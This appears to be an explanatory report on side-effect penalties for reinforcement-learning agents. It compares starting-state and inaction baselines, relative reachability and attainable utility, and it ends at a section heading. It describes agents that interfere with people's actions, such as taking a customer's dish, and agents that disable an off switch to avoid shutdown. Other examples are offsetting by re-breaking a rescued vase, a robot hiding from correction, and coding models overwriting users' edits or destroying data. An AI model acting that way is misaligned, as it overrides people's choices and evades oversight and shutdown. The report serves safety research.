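# Separating an AI agent's part in irreversible change from what people and nature do

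## Why a penalty on irreversible change needs to know who caused it

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways its task did not ask for. Many such penalties focus on irreversible change, meaning a change after which no sequence of actions can return the world to some earlier state. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room gives it no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path, and cannot list everything else it might break. A general penalty for irreversible change is meant to cover what the designer leaves out. But people and natural processes also make irreversible changes all the time, and an agent penalized for those changes has a reason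 to stop them.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this defect with a simulated conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, laid out as a grid of squares. The belt carries a dish one square to the right each time the agent acts, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, whether or not the dish is eaten. It can take either of two equally long routes, but on one of them it pushes the dish off the belt. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer either route. Suppose it is then penalized whenever the world's starting state, with the dish uneaten, can no longer be restored. If the customer eats the dish, the agent is penalized. If the agent pushes the dish off the belt, it avoids the penalty because the dish could still be put back. The agent therefore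 stops the customer from eating, a behaviour researchers call interference.

### States, rewards and reachability

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the agent stands, where the dish is, and whether anyone has eaten it. At each step the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state if chance is involved. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward, after a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards more than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

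One of the available actions is to do nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues give the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This is simple on a grid but much less so elsewhere. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field's open problems, points out that a robot carrying a heavy box is not really passive if it suddenly stops what it is doing. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash.

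Reachability measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability R(x; y) is the expected value of γ raised to the power N, where N is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor used only for reachability. The value is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it cannot get there. If a broken vase takes ten steps to mend and γ is 0.99, the state with the vase intact has a reachability of about 0.90. When γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability of ever arriving. An irreversible change is one that reduces the reachability of some earlier state to 0.

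The penalty itself has a standard form. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where the baseline is the state with which the designer compares the actual one, d is a measure of how far the two have come apart, and β is a weight. Lindner and colleagues observe that most proposals in the literature fit this form and differ in how they fill in the three parts.

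The simplest choice for d is 1 − R(current; baseline), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after a single irreversible change, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. It measures how much less reachable each state is from the current state than from the baseline, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results over all states. Breaking a second vase now increases the penalty because it makes more states unreachable.

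The weight β determines which rewards can outweigh the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible change would stop an agent from making an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a suitable weight, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Finding the right weight is still a research problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from a related penalty on changes in how well an agent could pursue a range of other goals. It replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

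### When the starting state is the baseline

The obvious baseline for the penalty is the state of the world when the agent began work. This works in a room that holds only a robot and a vase. Nothing else in the room moves, so the robot caused every difference from the starting state, and the penalty doesn't need a way to work out who caused what.

That no longer holds when something other than the agent can also cause change. Suppose the agent in the restaurant can always put the dish back where it was. A run lasts five steps, the customer eats at the third, the task reward is 10, and β is 2, with no discounting. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the starting state becomes unreachable at step three, and the agent loses 2 at each of steps three, four and five, which leaves it with a total of 4. If it pushes the dish off the belt, it receives no penalty and its total is 10. It would push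 the dish away even if doing so meant losing half the task reward. If a cautious designer raises β to 3, the agent only becomes willing to give up more reward to stop the customer.

(In the original gridworld the dish cannot return to its first position, so the simple measure charges the full amount whatever the agent does and gives it no reason to interfere; relative reachability does give it one. Victoria Krakovna, the paper's lead author, called this an artefact of the grid in an interview on the podcast AXRP.)

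*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described the general problem two years earlier. An agent penalized for distance from the initial state will resist every source of change, including the natural evolution of its environment. By that reasoning, the problem extends beyond customers and sushi to natural changes such as fruit ripening and snow melting.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) turned the complaint into an exact test in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The test compares policies with a default course of action, such as doing nothing, when the task reward is set to zero everywhere so that only the penalty term remains. There is an interference incentive if some policy does better than the default from the initial state. In the calculation above, the default scores −6 and pushing the dish away scores 0, so the incentive is present. The definition does not require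 harm, so catching a vase that the wind is about to topple also counts as interference if the task did not call for it and the agent does it because of the penalty term.

The same paper shows that the incentive arises even when the formula does not include the starting state. Its basic proposal rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A person who eats a sandwich makes every future task involving it impossible, so the agent gains by taking the sandwich away. In the smallest example, which has two states, the default action leads from the first state to the second, but for most ways of choosing future tasks the agent does better by staying in the first. Both schemes penalize the agent for lost possibilities regardless of who caused the loss.

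### A model with an agent, a person and a vase

To say who lost them, one needs a way of answering "what if" questions. The usual tool is a structural causal model: a set of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of other variables and of factors outside the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains it with a forest fire that a dropped match or a bolt of lightning can start. The same structure serves for a vase:

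- A = 1 if the agent knocks the vase, and 0 if it leaves the vase alone.
- P = 1 if a person knocks the vase, and 0 otherwise.
- V = 1 if the vase breaks, with the equation V = max(A, P).

The last equation means that one knock is enough to break the vase. If it took two knocks at once, the equation would be V = min(A, P). Factors outside the model, such as the agent's programming and the person's mood, determine A and P. Each equation works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right side sets the left. Changing A can therefore change V, but breaking the vase by other means does not change whether the agent knocked it.

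An intervention sets one variable directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), this overrides the variable's normal equation and leaves all the others unchanged. If the agent knocks the vase and the person does not, then A = 1, P = 0 and V = 1. To find what would have happened if the agent had not knocked it, we replace the equation for A with A = 0 and solve again. The person still does nothing, so V = 0. If only the person knocks the vase, it still breaks when we set A to 0. The same is true if both knock it, even though the agent did hit the vase. This last case causes considerable problems later in the report.

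Interference needs one more option. Let A = 2 stand for the agent stepping into the person's way, and let P be 0 whenever A is 2. Blocking the person does not touch the vase, so the equation for V now reads: V = 1 if A = 1 or P = 1, and V = 0 otherwise. With a person who is about to knock the vase, a penalty based on the starting state gives these charges:

| What the agent does | Does the person knock the vase? | Does the vase break? | Charge |
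|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone (A = 0) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Knocks it (A = 1) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Blocks the person (A = 2) | No | No | 0 |

An agent that stands aside pays as much as one that smashes the vase, and only blocking the person is free.

A causal model gives definite answers about what caused an event, but those answers depend on the model. Halpern stresses that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another, and that a factor can't be identified as a cause unless the model has a variable for it. He regards this as a merit because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. If a penalty relies on such a model, any error in how the agent models other people becomes an error in its penalty.

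### The remedy as an argument

If the fault lies in charging the agent for what others do, the natural repair is to stop doing so. Set out as an argument, the repair runs as follows:

1. The penalty creates an incentive to interfere only by charging the agent for changes that others make.
2. The agent's own changes can be told apart from the rest.
3. So a penalty that charges the agent for its own changes alone removes the incentive.

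*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a very passive policy, so as to leave "only changes attributable to the agent's intervention". Krakovna and colleagues (2020) write that the default policy is meant to filter out outcomes that the agent did not cause. Comparison with doing nothing is still the common choice, according to the literature summary in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

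On AXRP, Krakovna said that any difference from the world in which the agent does nothing counts as something the agent caused. This makes the second claim true by definition, but the vase that two parties knock at once suggests that the definition will sometimes fail to pick out what the agent really did.

The sections that follow test each claim on small cases. The word "only" in the first claim matters because an agent's own acts can change what people go on to do. Their conduct is then among the agent's effects, which gives it a new reason to manage them. The step to the third claim also has an unstated condition, that the penalty can't fall below zero. If the agent got credit whenever fewer things broke than would have broken without it, the penalty would never penalize it for the customer's meal but would still reward it for taking the dish.

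Telling one's own changes from other people's is also a practical problem for AI coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they came across edits a user had made while the model was working. OpenAI responded by training the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarding it for not reverting them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training agents to undo their own changes after long runs while protecting the user's. GPT-5.5 did this better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but in simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work it more often treated existing work as its own.

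OpenAI's July 2026 card for the GPT-5.6 models reports that, on tasks where a user's changes appeared midway, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for not overwriting them, but only 0.44 for both preserving them and completing the task correctly. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as losing data. None of these cards attributes the behaviour to a reachability penalty, but they do show that developers have to train and measure the skill described in the second claim.

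### Cause, blame and penalty

"The agent's part" can mean what the agent caused, what it is to blame for, or what its designers should penalize it for in training, and these often differ.

Halpern uses the example of a firing squad to separate cause from blame. Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets, nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. Only the marksman with the live bullets caused the death, but each of the ten bears a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame depends on what a person knew, or ought to have known, when acting. Similarly, a doctor whose drug kills a patient has caused the death, but may be blameless if he did not know the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure.

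Accounts of legal and moral responsibility make the same division. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two models of responsibility, each with one condition about control and one about knowledge. In the model based on negligence, the party must have caused the damage, and the damage must have been reasonably foreseeable. People's ordinary judgements separate the two less cleanly. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI system both intended a harm, participants rated the human as more of a cause, even when the human was further from the outcome in the chain of events. Intuitions about who caused an outcome are therefore unreliable evidence for a formula that has to treat an AI agent and a person alike.

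Neither standard applies to a training penalty, because its purpose is to change behaviour and it works on anything that responds to incentives. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, notes that a goal-directed system changes its behaviour when its incentives change, and compares this with bacteria that move towards nutrients and away from toxins. A penalty can therefore work on a system that deserves no blame. A designer may have good reason to penalise an agent for damage it could not have foreseen, since the penalty teaches it to avoid that damage next time.

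Sometimes a disagreement about cause doesn't affect incentives. Suppose a trainer gives a penalty of 1 to whichever of ten marksmen fired the live bullets and no penalty to the other nine. Before the shot, each marksman has a one in ten chance of being penalized, so each has an expected penalty of 0.1, the same as if the trainer had penalized all ten according to blame.

In the restaurant example, by contrast, the starting-state penalty fails because the agent responds to it by taking the customer's lunch. Penalizing the agent for what the customer eats may well be unfair, but that is not the problem here. A penalty built on a correct account of causation would fail in the same way if the agent could lower it by doing something nobody wants, and a rough account might work well enough if the agent had no such option.

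## Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent

The usual remedy replaces the starting state with the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. At each step, the penalty compares the actual world with this baseline. A designer computes the baseline by simulating the environment from the starting state with the agent choosing "do nothing" every time. In the sushi restaurant, the customer eats the dish in this simulation too, so the agent isn't penalized for the eaten dish. In the five-step run with a task reward of 10 and a weight of 2, an agent that leaves the dish alone now finishes with 10 instead of 4. An agent that pushes the dish off the belt also finishes with 10, because the dish can still be put back and the customer can still eat it. The agent therefore no longer gains by interfering, but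 it isn't penalized for it either.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that every baseline rests on an assumption about what should be protected. Comparing the world with its starting state makes sense if the world is already how people want it, but this also penalizes changes such as the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline instead assumes that the processes under way at the start are worth keeping, so it allows the clock to run and the customer to eat.

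### What "without the agent" could mean

The run without the agent is easy to define on a grid with a "do nothing" action. Elsewhere, "without the agent" could mean that nobody ever switched it on, that it is standing idle, or that something else is doing its job, and the agent's penalty depends on which meaning is chosen.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they send the start signal down a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal arrives and ¬X that it doesn't. The AI then maximizes u − μR, where u measures success at the task, μ is a weight, and R measures how far the world given X differs from the world given ¬X. One version of R starts from a list of millions or billions of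 unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If w stands for one complete set of values for those facts, then

R = the largest value, over all w, of |P(w given X) − P(w given ¬X)|

The hope is that an AI could not seize much power without changing some of these facts. The formula uses ordinary conditional probability, whereas a structural causal model would use an intervention. This is fairly harmless because the wire is noisy. If chance alone decides whether the signal arrives, learning that it failed tells us almost nothing else about the world.

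If designers press the switch and nothing happens, they will suspect a fault and press it again, so the world "without" the AI will soon contain it. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this problem and suggest making the AI disregard later attempts to start it. They also propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. Any visible difference would then come from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence. This might suit a program that answers questions, but not a robot that waits on tables, because people would see whether it was running.

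Most later work uses the idle reading, in which the agent is present and switched on but always takes the "do nothing" action. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs from never deploying the agent, because its presence alone can influence what happens. Suppose the restaurant's staff see the robot standing still, assume it has broken down, and stop the belt until a technician comes. In the idle world, the customer never gets the dish. When the robot works normally, the belt runs and the customer eats, so the comparison penalizes the robot for the meal. The robot can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away, so it again has an incentive to interfere.

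As a third possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein consider putting a substitute in the box, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages, to answer if the AI stays off. A coherent answer would then no longer reveal that the AI was on. But the AI would minimize its penalty by imitating the substitute perfectly, and the designers would have gained nothing by building it. To avoid this, Armstrong and Levinstein compare only worlds in which the advice turned out well. If the substitute picks one of a thousand stocks at random, it picks the best performer one time in a thousand. The AI is allowed to make that outcome more likely, as long as everything else looks as it would have after a lucky guess.

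In a restaurant where the robot's task is to make an omelette, the three readings give these charges for a broken egg and an eaten dish:

| The world without the robot | Egg | Dish | Charge for the egg | Charge for the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switched it on, and nobody noticed | Intact | Eaten | 1 | 0 |
| It stands idle, and the staff stop the belt | Intact | Uneaten | 1 | 1 |
| A cook makes the omelette instead | Broken | Eaten | 0 | 0 |

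The substitute gives a sensible answer about the egg, but it would also excuse real damage. If people would otherwise have bought a rival robot that floods kitchens, this one could flood the kitchen without penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses a more neutral comparison. It defines how the world moves from one state to the next without the agent, using a rule separate from any action the agent could take, and lets people go on improving their surroundings in that world. The paper uses this comparison to mark the point below which deploying an agent has done harm, but a side-effect penalty could use the same rule. The paper also mentions Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to compare against an agent that delegates every decision to a human.

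This comparison gives stranger results when several actors are involved. Suppose we judge how other drivers affect someone on a motorway by imagining that they had all stayed home. The baseline is then an empty road, and ordinary traffic counts as a large effect because it stops the person from driving at 120 miles an hour. Hardly anyone would describe a normal commute that way. A company with a fleet of delivery robots must also choose whether its baseline leaves out one robot or all of them. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of AIs could have a large impact together even if each has a small one.

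It can also be unclear when the imagined run should begin. A training episode has a first step, but an agent that works for months has no obvious one. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes control of a moving car from a human. The car is already moving in the starting state, so it soon crashes in the inaction baseline. If the agent is penalized only for losses relative to that baseline, it is not penalized for damage the crash would have done anyway.

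Somebody therefore has to choose the default, and the theory so far offers little help. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, leave the choice of default policy to future work, but want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is neither safe nor useful. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a recent proposal for pricing the risks of AI agents, makes the default a term of the contract. An action counts as having a side effect if it changes the likely future of a listed item, such as a database, a financial ledger or a legal commitment, compared with the agreed "do nothing" action, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change by itself. Because the parties fix the default in advance, the operator can't later pick whichever default gives the lowest price, but the parties can still agree on a bad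 one.

### Two formulas for the difference

Once there is a baseline, the designer needs a measure of how far the actual world has departed from it. Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability as

d = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and R is reachability as before. The cut-off at zero applies to each state separately, before the sum.

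Turner and colleagues generalized the idea. Being able to reach a state is only one kind of ability, so they consider a set G of arbitrary goals, each with its own reward function. Let v_g(x) be the most reward an agent could collect from state x if it pursued goal g. The attainable utility measure is then

d = (1/|G|) × the sum over all goals g of |v_g(baseline) − v_g(current)|

The goals don't need to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour on their grids. They took this as evidence that abilities are linked. For example, an agent that wrecks a factory's equipment becomes worse at many unrelated jobs.

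Besides measuring different things, the two formulas treat gains differently. Relative reachability uses a truncated difference, which ignores gains, while attainable utility uses an absolute difference, which penalizes gains as much as losses. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a designer can combine either measure with either type of difference.

Both formulas measure the agent's own abilities. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls such measures indexical and contrasts them with lists of facts about the world, like the one that starts in Dhaka. A customer's lost lunch doesn't affect an indexical measure unless it changes what the agent can bring about. A powerful enough agent could also do a great deal of damage without losing any of its options.

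### A test for interference, and a proof

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues state their test for interference as a formula. With the task reward at zero, the agent receives only the side-effect term, written as an auxiliary reward a(T) at each time T. The value of a policy π from the starting state is the expected discounted sum

W(π) = the expected value of a(0) + γ a(1) + γ² a(2) + …

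There is an interference incentive if some policy π has W(π) > W(default).

In the two-state example, the agent is rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable. The default action leads irreversibly from state 0 to state 1, and each future task is to reach one of the two states. Krakovna and colleagues show that staying in state 0 is worth more than the default whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) F(1), where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the task is to reach state 0 or state 1. With γ at 0.9, the default is worth more only if F(1) is at least ten times F(0). If the two tasks are equally likely and the auxiliary reward has a weight of 1, the default is worth 0.545 and staying is worth 0.95.

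One remedy filters out future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. It considers the agent's actual state at time T and the state the default policy would have led to. A hypothetical agent sets out from each state towards the goal of a future task. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there. If the actual state is n steps from the goal and the default state is m steps away, the reward is γ raised to the larger of n and m. For example, if a person would eat a sandwich by default, m is infinite for every task that needs the sandwich, so the reward for those tasks is zero even if the agent takes the sandwich and keeps it safe.

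In the two-state example, the filter leaves the value of the default at 0.545 and lowers the value of staying to 0.50. Preserving state 0 no longer earns anything after the first moment, and staying there puts the agent one step further from state 1.

For deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same states, the paper proves that this works in general. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy and any future task. At time T the reward for that task is γ^max(n, m).
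2. The larger of n and m is at least m. Since γ is below 1, a higher power of it is smaller, so γ^max(n, m) is at most γ^m.
3. Add up over all tasks and all times. The weights are never negative and don't depend on the policy, so W(π) is at most the total that results from putting γ^m everywhere.
4. An agent that follows the default is always in the default state. For this agent n equals m, and its reward is exactly γ^m every time. The total in step 3 is therefore W(default), and no policy can exceed it.

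Step 4 of the proof requires a deterministic world, because chance could make the real run and the imagined run differ even if the agent does nothing. Step 3 requires that the agent can't affect the default states, which is true if the imagined run begins at the start and leaves out the agent's later actions.

The same guarantee covers relative reachability. In a deterministic world, the filtered reward γ^max(n, m) equals γ^m − max(γ^m − γ^n, 0). The agent can't influence the first term, and the second is the loss that relative reachability penalizes. The argument works for any penalty that is never negative and is zero when the agent follows the default, so the condition is rather easy to meet. The test also applies only to an agent with no task. An agent with a task has to depart from the default, and interference might then benefit it. This happened in the earlier restaurant example, where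 the staff stopped the belt. An idle robot would incur no penalty, as the theorem requires, but a working robot could reduce its penalty by taking the dish.

### Why the form of the subtraction matters

The following calculation, which is not from the papers, shows how a penalty can pass the formal test and still encourage interference. The agent's task requires it to break one egg. By default, the customer eats one dish. Each lost item counts as 1, so the baseline loss is 1, for the dish. The table gives the penalty under five rules.

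| Rule | Agent idle, customer eats | Agent only takes the dish | Agent breaks the egg, customer eats | Agent breaks the egg and takes the dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses since the start | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Signed difference from the baseline | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total difference, cut off at zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference for each item, cut off at zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute difference for each item | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

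The signed difference is the number of losses in the actual world minus the number in the baseline. The baseline number is 1 whatever the agent does, so the rule subtracts a constant from the original penalty. Taking the dish still lowers the agent's penalty by exactly 1, just as it did when the starting state was the baseline, so even a perfectly computed inaction baseline would not change the agent's incentive to take it.

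If the total is cut off at zero, an idle agent no longer has a reason to take the dish, so the rule passes the formal test. But an agent that has already broken the egg will still take the dish to offset that damage. Its penalty is 1 if the customer eats and 0 if it takes the dish, because the saved dish cancels out the broken egg.

Applying the cutoff to each item separately prevents this exchange. The egg adds 1 to the penalty and the dish adds 0, whether or not the customer eats it, so the agent gains nothing by taking the dish. With absolute differences, the penalty is 1 if the agent leaves the dish alone and 2 if it takes it, which discourages interference.

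Relative reachability adds up losses over states of the whole world, and it isn't obvious that this gives the same result as adding them up item by item. Consider an egg that is either intact or broken and a dish that is either uneaten or eaten, which together have four joint states. Assume the egg can be broken and the dish eaten, but neither change can be reversed. In the baseline state the egg is intact and the dish eaten, so the only reachable states are that one and the one where the egg is broken and the dish eaten.

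- If the agent breaks the egg and the customer eats, only the state with both items gone is reachable. The agent has lost one of the baseline's two states, so the penalty is 1/4.
- If the agent breaks the egg and takes the dish, two states are reachable, with the egg broken and the dish either uneaten or eaten. The state with an intact egg and an eaten dish is again out of reach. Access to the uneaten dish is a gain, which counts as zero, so the penalty is again 1/4.

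So the truncated formula passes the test. The absolute version gives 1/4 without interference and 1/2 with it, the same ratio as in the table. If the designer summed gains and losses across states before truncating the total, the penalty would fall from 1/4 to 0 when the agent took the dish, and the incentive to interfere would return.

The result assumes that the customer could still eat the rescued dish later. If the agent threw it into the sea, every state in which the customer has eaten it would become unreachable, and relative reachability would penalize the agent for that. The formula therefore discourages an agent from making the meal permanently impossible but does not discourage it from postponing the meal indefinitely.

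### Experiments on small grids

The first direct comparison of baselines appeared in the 2018 paper and its 2019 revision. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on the restaurant grid with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 50 and ended the episode. The agents explored less and less over 9,000 episodes and then not at all for another 1,000. The researchers combined three baselines with several measures of difference and ran each combination with 20 random seeds. They scored behaviour on a scale hidden from the agents, where 1 meant reaching the goal without touching the dish and 0 meant taking the dish off the belt.

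On this grid, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it sometimes happened to choose the route through the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both lowered the score to 0, which was worse than using no penalty. With the inaction baseline, every penalty brought the score close to 1.

Penalties using truncated and absolute differences performed similarly on this grid. But the agent could reach its goal without breaking anything, so it never had damage of its own to cancel out, and the experiment couldn't reveal the flaw in truncating only the total. The researchers also chose the weight β separately for each penalty, trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. The scores therefore show what each penalty can achieve when the designer already knows which behaviour is right.

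Turner and colleagues found the same pattern on a different grid, where a pallet moves towards a person and the agent should reach its goal without blocking the pallet. They tested seven agents, including one with no penalty. Only the agent whose penalty used the starting state as its baseline stopped the pallet.

In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tested the filter on future tasks. They trained agents for 50,000 episodes on a version of the restaurant and counted acts of interference over the last 1,000. This time they set the weight to the highest value that still let the agent collect its full task reward, without considering interference. They also estimated the default from the agent's experience of doing nothing, whereas the earlier study had used a perfect simulator.

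| Agent in the 2020 restaurant | Interference per episode |
|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact calculation | 1 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact calculation | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, learned approximation | 0.64 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, learned approximation | 0.05 |

The exact agents calculated how achievable each future task was, and the researchers averaged their results over 10 random seeds. The approximate agents estimated it with a small neural network, the only option when there are too many states for a table, and their results come from 50 seeds. The baseline removed interference completely for the exact agents and cut it by more than 90% for the approximate ones. It didn't make the agents less careful on the four grids that tested for ordinary side effects, such as hitting a vase or pushing a box into a corner, where the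 results were the same with and without it.

In the 2020 restaurant experiment, the route that disturbed the dish was longer than the one that left it alone, so the task already favoured good behaviour. The experiment shows that the filter removes the penalty's own incentive to interfere, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if the dish were in its way.

More recent work has used the comparison with inaction in richer settings, but mostly to study other questions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies absolute differences from a "defer" or "do nothing" action to language-model agents on coding problems and text-based games. It reports violation rates and the reward the agents kept, which don't show whether an agent would obstruct other people's changes. The clearest evidence on interference still comes from grids with one dish or one pallet.

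Outside a gridworld, nobody can simulate exactly what would have happened without the agent, so the baseline has to be predicted. Naiff and Goel point out that if the agent makes this prediction itself, it has an incentive to adjust its model of the world until its own impact looks small. For example, if it came to predict that a vase would have fallen anyway, it could break the vase without penalty.

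### Indifference, and the cost of going further

A truncated penalty with the inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to take the dish and hardly any reason to leave it, so a small advantage on the task can determine what it does. For example, if the route through the belt takes two steps and the route around it takes three, then with a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the shorter route is worth 8.1 and the longer one 7.29. The agent therefore gains 0.81 by knocking the dish aside. Increasing β doesn't prevent this, because β multiplies a penalty of zero.

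Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties on a grid where an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch first. The inaction baseline compares the agent's behavior with what would happen if it did nothing, in which case it would be shut down. Relative to that baseline, disabling the switch only increases what the agent can reach, and a truncated penalty ignores increases. The agents with truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while the agents with absolute versions, which also penalize increases, left it alone.

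Turner and colleagues chose absolute differences because they heavily penalize gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals. A factory robot that hides from the people who want to correct it, for example, becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than it would be if they switched it off. The same feature also penalizes the agent for taking a customer's dish.

But an absolute difference also penalizes an agent for preventing harm. If the wind is about to topple a vase, the vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that catches it is penalized for the difference. Krakovna and colleagues list this as a drawback, because absolute differences can impede desirable changes more than a penalty on losses alone. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is also absolute and has the same problem. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, it hits in the world without the AI, so a low-impact AI will refuse to deflect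 it.

They propose a way round this in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser at the asteroid. Alice's penalty counts only the worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever she says, so giving the right coordinate has almost no impact. The same holds for Bob, so both can give the right coordinate and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement relies on neither AI noticing that the other is active. It also relies on people knowing in advance which rescue they want, so it doesn't help with the vase that happens to be falling as the robot goes by.

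Other researchers prefer to penalize only harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the consequences of an action before taking it. The method compares each action with doing nothing and is meant to penalize only the negative effects. This removes the penalty for rescues, but an agent that ignores every gain is again indifferent to the customer's lunch.

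In both the falling vase and sushi dish examples, something that would be gone by default is still there because the agent intervened. A truncated difference penalizes neither intervention and an absolute difference penalizes both, so neither measure can encourage saving the vase while forbidding the agent from taking the sushi. Lindner and colleagues conclude that measures of this kind still need some notion of which effects are good or bad. Giving more weight to the things people care about, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, would not be enough by itself, because with absolute differences a heavier weight on intact vases increases the penalty for saving one. The penalty would also need to reflect that people want the vase to survive and the customer to eat.

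## When the agent's earlier actions become part of the default

The inaction baseline removes the robot's reason to take a customer's dish, but it creates a problem when the agent's job is to change what would otherwise happen. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under an inaction baseline, the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers use the term offsetting for when an agent undoes its own earlier effect to return the world to the baseline.

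The agent gets the reward once, when it rescues the vase, but gets a penalty at every step where the world differs from the baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline soon contains a broken vase while the actual world contains an intact one. Suppose the reward is 50, the penalty is 0.5 a step, and the baseline vase is broken for the last 15 steps of a run. An agent that leaves the vase safe finishes with 42.5. An agent that puts the vase back, so that it breaks three steps later than in the baseline, gets the penalty for only those three steps and finishes with 48.5. Turner and colleagues describe the same fault in a factory, where a robot would build a car and then immediately take it apart.

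Suppose an agent rescues a vase and then breaks it. If we measure the agent's effect from the start of the run, it has changed nothing, because the vase would have broken anyway, but if we measure from just after the rescue, it has destroyed a vase that was safe.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the vase environment in runs of 20 steps, using the same training procedure as for the sushi restaurant. The table shows what the agents did after taking the vase off the belt.

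| Measure of difference | Starting state | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of reaching the baseline, discounted | Kept it safe | Put it back | Kept it safe |
| Difficulty of reaching the baseline, undiscounted | Kept it safe | Kept it safe | Kept it safe |
| Relative reachability, truncated, discounted | Kept it safe | Put it back | Kept it safe |
| Relative reachability, truncated, undiscounted | Kept it safe | Kept it safe | Kept it safe |
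| Relative reachability, absolute | Kept it safe | Put it back | Kept it safe |
| Attainable utility, truncated | Kept it safe | Sometimes put it back | Kept it safe |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Kept it safe | Put it back | Kept it safe |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour. Discounting matters because the agent needs a few steps to get from a rescued vase to a broken one, and a discounted measure counts that delay as a loss. Without discounting, a truncated penalty registers no loss, so the agent has nothing to offset. The researchers attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to training that probably hadn't converged.

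### Comparing one action at a time

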